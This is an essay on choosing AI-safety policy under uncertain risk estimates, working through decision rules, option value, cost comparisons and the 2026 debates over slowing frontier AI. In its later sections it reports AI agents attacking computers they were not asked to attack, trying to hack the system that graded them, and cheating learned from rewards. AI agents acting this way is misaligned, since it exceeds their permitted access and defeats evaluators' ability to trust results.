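A minister may have to act before anyone can narrow down the estimates she has been given. If her advisers' figures for the probability that AI is dangerous run from 1 to 30 per cent, and she has no good reason to prefer one of them, she can work out only a range of expected losses for each option. She can then choose by a rule designed for ranges, but there are several such rules, and they can lead to different choices from the same facts.

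### One table, four rules

Suppose the minister is choosing between doing nothing, funding a safety programme, and joining a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. The losses below are invented. The programme halves the damage if AI is dangerous and causes a small loss if AI is safe. The halt causes the same loss whether AI is dangerous or safe.

| Option | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is safe | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 30% | Largest regret |
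|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 300 | 200 |
| Safety programme | 500 | 5 | 9.95 | 153.5 | 53.5 |
| Halt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.05 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the programme's expected loss is 500p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 495p. At 1 per cent this is just below the expected loss from doing nothing, and the gap widens as p rises, so the programme is better than doing nothing across the whole range. The halt, with an expected loss of 100, is better than the programme once p exceeds about 19 per cent. The minister's range includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold, so she needs a rule to choose between the programme and the halt.

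A very cautious minister could use the rule that survived Elga's two bets, which decision theorists call gamma-maximin. It picks the option whose highest expected loss across the range of probabilities is lowest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) likens it to a game against an opponent who chooses the probability that hurts you most. Her three options have worst-case expected losses of 300, 153.5 and 100, so she chooses the halt, which has the lowest. The trouble is that only the top of the range counts, so whoever gives the highest figure in effect sets the policy. If the most pessimistic adviser lowered his figure from 30 to 19 per cent, the programme's worst case would fall to 99.05 and the minister would drop the halt, even if nobody else had changed their mind.

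Minimax regret takes both kinds of mistake into account. Regret is the difference between the expected loss of the option she chose and that of the best option at the same probability. If she funds the programme and p is 30 per cent, she does 53.5 worse than she would have done with a halt. If she orders the halt and p is 1 per cent, she does 90.05 worse than with the programme. She chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the programme. (If she ignored her range and compared the raw losses, the largest regrets would be 900, 400 and 100, and she would choose the halt.)

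The weakness of this rule is that an option she rejects can change her choice. Suppose her only options are the programme and a temporary pause, which loses 300 if AI is dangerous and 50 if it is safe. The largest regret is 28.5 for the programme and 42.55 for the pause, so she funds the programme. If somebody then proposes the halt, the programme's largest regret rises to 53.5, because at 30 per cent the halt would have been even better than the pause. The pause's largest regret stays at 42.55, so she switches to the pause. A campaigner who wants a pause could therefore get one by proposing a halt he knows she will reject.

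Under a third rule, maximality, the minister rejects an option only if some other single option is better at every probability in her range. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively traces the rule to the economist Amartya Sen. She rejects doing nothing, because the programme is better at every probability in her range, but she may choose either the programme or the halt. This fairly reflects her evidence, but it doesn't help her choose between the two, which is the most expensive decision she faces.

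Maximality can also permit an option that isn't the best at any probability. For example, a badly designed pause that loses 250 if AI is dangerous and 80 if it is safe beats the halt when p is below about 12 per cent and beats the programme when p is above 23 per cent. Maximality permits this pause because neither alternative beats it across the whole range, even though at every probability at least one of them beats it.

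E-admissibility avoids this by keeping only options that are best at some probability in the range. It keeps the programme and the halt and excludes the badly designed pause. But it can also exclude a good compromise. Suppose the earlier, better pause lost 53 instead of 50 when AI was safe. It would then never be the best option, though it would come within half a point of the best at a probability near 19 per cent. E-admissibility would exclude it, even though its largest regret, 45.5, would be smaller than that of the programme or the halt.

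None of the four rules allows the minister to do nothing. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility, and note that all three reject an option if another does better on every probability in the set. Minimax regret does too. This agreement depends on where the range of probabilities starts. Doing nothing beats the programme when p is below 0.99 per cent, so if the range started at 0.5 per cent, maximality and E-admissibility would permit doing nothing. A minister using either rule needs a reason to exclude the lowest estimates, but doesn't need an exact figure.

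### Losses that nobody can reverse

People who want action despite uncertainty often appeal to the precautionary principle. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the minister's case, this version supports the programme. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove that it is safe. They are closer to gamma-maximin and would support the halt.

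Irreversibility also makes waiting valuable. Suppose the minister now puts p at 10 per cent, so the programme has an expected loss of 54.5 and the other two options 100 each. She could instead choose a one-year pause that adds 10 to her loss and will reveal whether AI is dangerous. She can then order the halt and lose another 100 if it is, or go ahead and lose nothing more if it isn't. Her expected loss is 10 + 0.1 × 100, or 20, which is less than half the programme's.

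The improvement, which economists call option value, comes from being able to choose after she has learned the answer. She couldn't get it by building the AI first and stopping if it proved dangerous, because by then it might be too late. If she might learn nothing from the pause and have to fall back on the programme, pausing is worthwhile only when the chance of getting the answer is above about 22 per cent.

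Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, changed his mind partly on the basis of this condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

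Stopping can have irreversible effects too. If a hostile country takes the lead during a halt, the countries that stopped may never catch up, and people may die waiting for a cure. Option value is a reason to choose whichever option keeps more possibilities open, which isn't always the slower one.

### Five premises

The argument for making AI safety the top priority doesn't need an exact probability, but it does need more than a high risk:

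1. The credible range of probabilities for an AI catastrophe is not negligible.
2. The loss would be enormous and irreversible.
3. Early work can reduce the risk.
4. Companies and governments do too little of that work.
5. No other use of the same resources would do more good.

The first four premises make AI safety a priority, but making it the top priority also requires the fifth. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement contains no probability and doesn't rank AI above the other dangers, so people with very different estimates could sign it, and they need only the first four premises to defend it.

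Even some critics of these estimates accept that a high enough figure would be decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay at AI as Normal Technology that the estimates are too unreliable for policy, but they write that a 10 per cent risk over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society. They concede slightly too much, because a large risk that nobody could reduce wouldn't deserve the most money.

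In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends the first two premises together. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was building on an earlier paper with Matthew Connolly and responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today.

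Price argues that the consequences of an error should determine who bears the burden of proof. A hospital admits many people with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so he thinks people who want to dismiss one need an extremely strong case.

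Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had argued for hours the day before that it was too cold to launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed estimated it at about 1 in 100. Price admits the parallel is imperfect, because the engineers who opposed the launch had designed the part that worried them, whereas nobody has built the AI systems that cause the most concern.

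The probability needed to justify action also depends on the action proposed. In the minister's table, the programme is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above about 1 per cent, but the halt is better than the programme only above about 19 per cent. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate a danger and pay for modest precautions, but justifying a halt also requires an argument about what it would achieve and what it would sacrifice.

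*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports the third premise. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, work that changes how developers behave can lower the risk.

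Economists would expect the fourth premise to hold, because a company pays the full cost of being careful and gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose slowing down for a year would cost a developer $20 billion and spare the world $1,000 billion in expected losses. If the developer's owners and staff would bear a thousandth of those losses, slowing down saves them only $1 billion, so the company carries on. Competition adds to the problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but none can risk slowing down alone.

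### Whether AI safety beats the alternatives

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because it compares AI safety with everything else the same people could do. A funder with $10 million could save 2,000 lives with malaria nets, at $5,000 per life. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, a grant of the same size for AI safety would need to lower the chance of everyone dying by 2,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 4 million, to do as much good.

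Suppose, as in the invented research programme from the previous section, that $10 billion of safety research would remove 1 per cent of the risk. An average $10 million grant would then remove one part in 100,000 of it. If the risk is 10 per cent, the grant lowers it by 1 in a million, which is about four times as good as spending the money on nets. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the nets are about 24 times as good as the grant. The two are equal at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. This is 200 times the research programme's break-even probability of 0.012 per cent, because the nets save a life for $5,000, while the break-even probability assumes a government willing to pay $1 million per life.

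A range of 1 to 30 per cent therefore easily justifies the research, but it doesn't show that the research is the best use of the money. Giving weight to future generations would lower the threshold, and a less optimistic view of the research would raise it.

The comparison also depends on who is choosing. A researcher has one career, and her choice should depend on where she in particular would do the most good. If she would be an excellent vaccine scientist and a mediocre alignment researcher, she may do more for humanity with vaccines even if AI is the greater danger. She should also consider what AI safety is short of, which may be managers or security engineers rather than more researchers.

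A funder needs to know what the next grant would achieve, which can change quickly. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many AI company employees to become very rich when their companies go public, and to spend some of the money on AI safety policy. He counts only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington that could use it, and warns that too much money in too few hands could provoke a backlash. If he is right, starting a new organisation may soon do more good than giving to an existing one.

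Governments can easily pay for both malaria nets and AI research, but they have little time to pass new laws and few officials who understand AI. For them, "top priority" mostly means that AI gets first claim on that time and those officials.

### The calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Zvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the full text and gives the number of signatories as 1,224.

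The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research. They see a "real risk" that AI capabilities will then improve too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier AI progress.

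The signatories want the option to slow down, but they aren't asking anybody to use it yet. The option can be valuable even to somebody who thinks it will probably go unused. Suppose the tools for slowing down cost 1 unit to develop, there is a 10 per cent chance that the world will need them, and having them would then save 50 units. They are worth 5 units in expectation. Dean Ball, who signed as an OpenAI employee, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

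The statement gives no probability of catastrophe. Zvi thinks it was deliberately vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares found it too soft. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance of over 90 per cent, and that a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed this way about its chance of collapsing. But closing a bridge only forces drivers to take a detour, so even a 2 per cent chance of collapse is reason enough to close it. Stopping AI would require a much larger sacrifice, and the size of that sacrifice is also disputed.

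The signatures show that concern about the pace of AI is common among prominent people at these companies, but not that most employees share it. By one count that Zvi quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed on the first day. Many of the others may not have seen the statement or may have preferred not to sign publicly.

Amodei, who signed it, went further in September and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident that July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could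 take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In Part 2, published in November, he proposed legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

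Amodei bases the case for urgency on recent events and never states a p(doom). He argues for the first four premises at some length. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't compare this with other uses of the same resources, but he hardly needs to, since he is mainly asking companies to take more time.

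Amodei has a commercial interest in how any slowdown works. He wants one that preserves the developers' commercial advantage and America's lead, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. His interest is a reason to check his plan for terms that favour the leading companies, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Part of his evidence concerns a rival's agents attacking a real company.

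### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him £10. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, paying saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If you lower the probability, he can always threaten more people. Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your money, though philosophers disagree about why.

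Critics suspect that the case for AI safety works in the same way. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works for anyone who accepts a range like 1 to 30 per cent, but it is weaker for someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and is told that the size of the stakes makes up for it. That person should ask for better evidence of the danger before paying for safety work.

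The problem can also come back when we consider one person's contribution. A researcher who expects to lower the risk by one in ten million saves 820 lives in expectation, but she will almost certainly make no difference. If ten thousand researchers each did as much, together they would achieve the reduction in risk that Gowers valued at over eight million lives. A society willing to pay for the whole group has no good reason to reject any member because her effect is small. The same is true of voters and of people who get vaccinated to stop an epidemic.

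### Caution on both sides

A precaution can itself have disastrous consequences. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes the "tech right", whose members fear that regulation will let China overtake the United States. Amodei shares some of this fear. In Part 2, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

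This objection is most damaging to people who choose by the worst case. In the minister's table, the halt always costs 100. If there were some chance that it would hand the lead to a hostile country, its expected cost might be anywhere from 100 to 400. Its worst case would then be 400, compared with 153.5 for the programme, and a minister using gamma-maximin would switch from the halt to the programme. The policy she chooses under this rule therefore depends on which possible disasters she includes.

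The answer is to compare the dangers on both sides rather than be cautious about only one. This considerably weakens the case for a unilateral halt, but does much less to weaken the case for safety research, outside evaluators or the tools the employees asked for, because none of these requires a country to fall behind.

### Benefits lost to delay

Effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, expect it to advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work. Texas Public Radio also names Jensen Huang as one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown. Delay does harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

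If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, as the previous section assumed, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.07 per cent of everyone alive. If we count only the lives of people alive now, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.07 percentage points, and a two-year delay if it lowers it by more than 0.15 percentage points. For somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent, a two-year delay therefore has to remove only about a seventieth of the risk to be worthwhile. Somebody who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject a two-year delay, because more people would die during the delay than could be saved by removing the whole risk.

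The more good someone expects from AI, the more a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If it would prevent half of all deaths, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk by over 0.7 percentage points. His position is still consistent because he expects a large reduction in risk, but on his own view, a slowdown that reduced it very little would be a terrible mistake.

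### Attention and present harms

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and harm the cause of AI safety. They accept much of the rest of the case, and write that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, and at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, most of which were never carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor even think Amodei's fear about the internet deserves study.

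They complain that the focus on extinction draws attention away from these better-supported concerns. The summer's agent attacks produced a few headlines, whereas Coxon's resignation and his talk of extinction drew enormous attention. These critics want a "big tent" movement with a broader idea of safety. Philip Ball is more suspicious of the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed.

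Narayanan and Kapoor show that extinction attracts more attention than hacking, but not that hacking would have attracted more without the talk of extinction. They acknowledge that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Published research offers some evidence that extinction does not crowd out other concerns. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction explicitly addressed extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. Kasirzadeh worries that politicians and the public still hear mostly about extinction, and that lawmakers may dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

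Price argues that we should care about both kinds of risk, and that regulators who ignore either handicap themselves. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise recommends judging all work to prevent harm from AI on its merits. These replies are right but incomplete, since Price concedes that time and money are limited. A government that can pass only one AI law this year still has to choose what goes in it, and outside audits that cover both cyberattacks and loss of control would be a sensible start.

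A broader movement also has drawbacks. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky, who wants different names for preventing extinction and for making sure banks' AI systems give fair loans, because they are different problems. Others told Albergotti that the word "safety" could become politically divisive if it also covered bias and diversity. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Leicht, who fears that a broad coalition would back misguided proposals.

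### Experts who don't expect a catastrophe

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, rejects the first premise. He has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence by getting bigger, because they don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as a social species. He expects engineers to be able to build goals and limits into future systems, and people to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building it and fixing what goes wrong.

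Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to grow more capable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the transformation will take decades because so many bottlenecks lie between a more capable system and its effects on the world. That would leave time to adapt. He also says he is glad people are researching existential threats.

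Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, focuses on the recent incidents. It argues that OpenAI's agents used tactics they had learned in training, where undetected cheating had earned rewards, and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The authors see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They worry more about people using AI to do harm, and point out that a nuclear war that killed billions would be unthinkable even if it didn't cause extinction.

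These are serious reasons for a low estimate, but their implications differ. If LeCun is right about language models, the danger is further off, and safety research on today's systems may not apply to whatever replaces them. If Narayanan is right about bottlenecks, there will be more time to use what researchers learn. The Breakthrough Journal's account of the Hugging Face incident is compatible with Amodei's concern, since a system that learns to cheat because cheating is rewarded can cause damage without a will of its own.

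Price would ask each of these sceptics how sure they are. In the minister's table, a person should prefer doing nothing to the programme only if they put p below about 1 per cent. A sceptic may well be that confident, but other leading scientists in the field disagree, and the sceptic should allow for the chance that they are right. The burden of proof on sceptics also has limits, because society could hardly introduce anything new if they had to disprove every disaster that a few experts found plausible. Price says that a practical answer to this worry has to rely on experts' judgement, which helps less when the experts are divided.

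### Work that might not help

Somebody can accept that the danger is large and still doubt the third premise, because safety work can also speed up AI. Amodei admits in Part 2 that Anthropic accelerates the field by being a leading company, though he thinks this position also helps it raise standards elsewhere. He argues that other companies copy good safety practices once job candidates start asking about them. Outsiders can't easily check whether that influence outweighs the acceleration.

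Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of removing 2 per cent of the risk and a 40 per cent chance of adding the same amount. On average it removes 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4 per cent of the risk, a fifth of what its supporters hope for. If the chances are even, it does no good on average, however high p(doom) is. A higher estimate of p(doom) doesn't help decide whether to fund such a project, because it increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

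Different kinds of safety work carry different risks of backfiring. An evaluator who checks whether a company keeps its safety promises is less likely to speed up AI development than a researcher who makes AI more useful. But the evaluator could give the public false confidence if the company controlled what she saw. A funder who is sure of the danger but unsure of the remedy could start with work like the evaluator's and pay for studies of what earlier safety projects changed.
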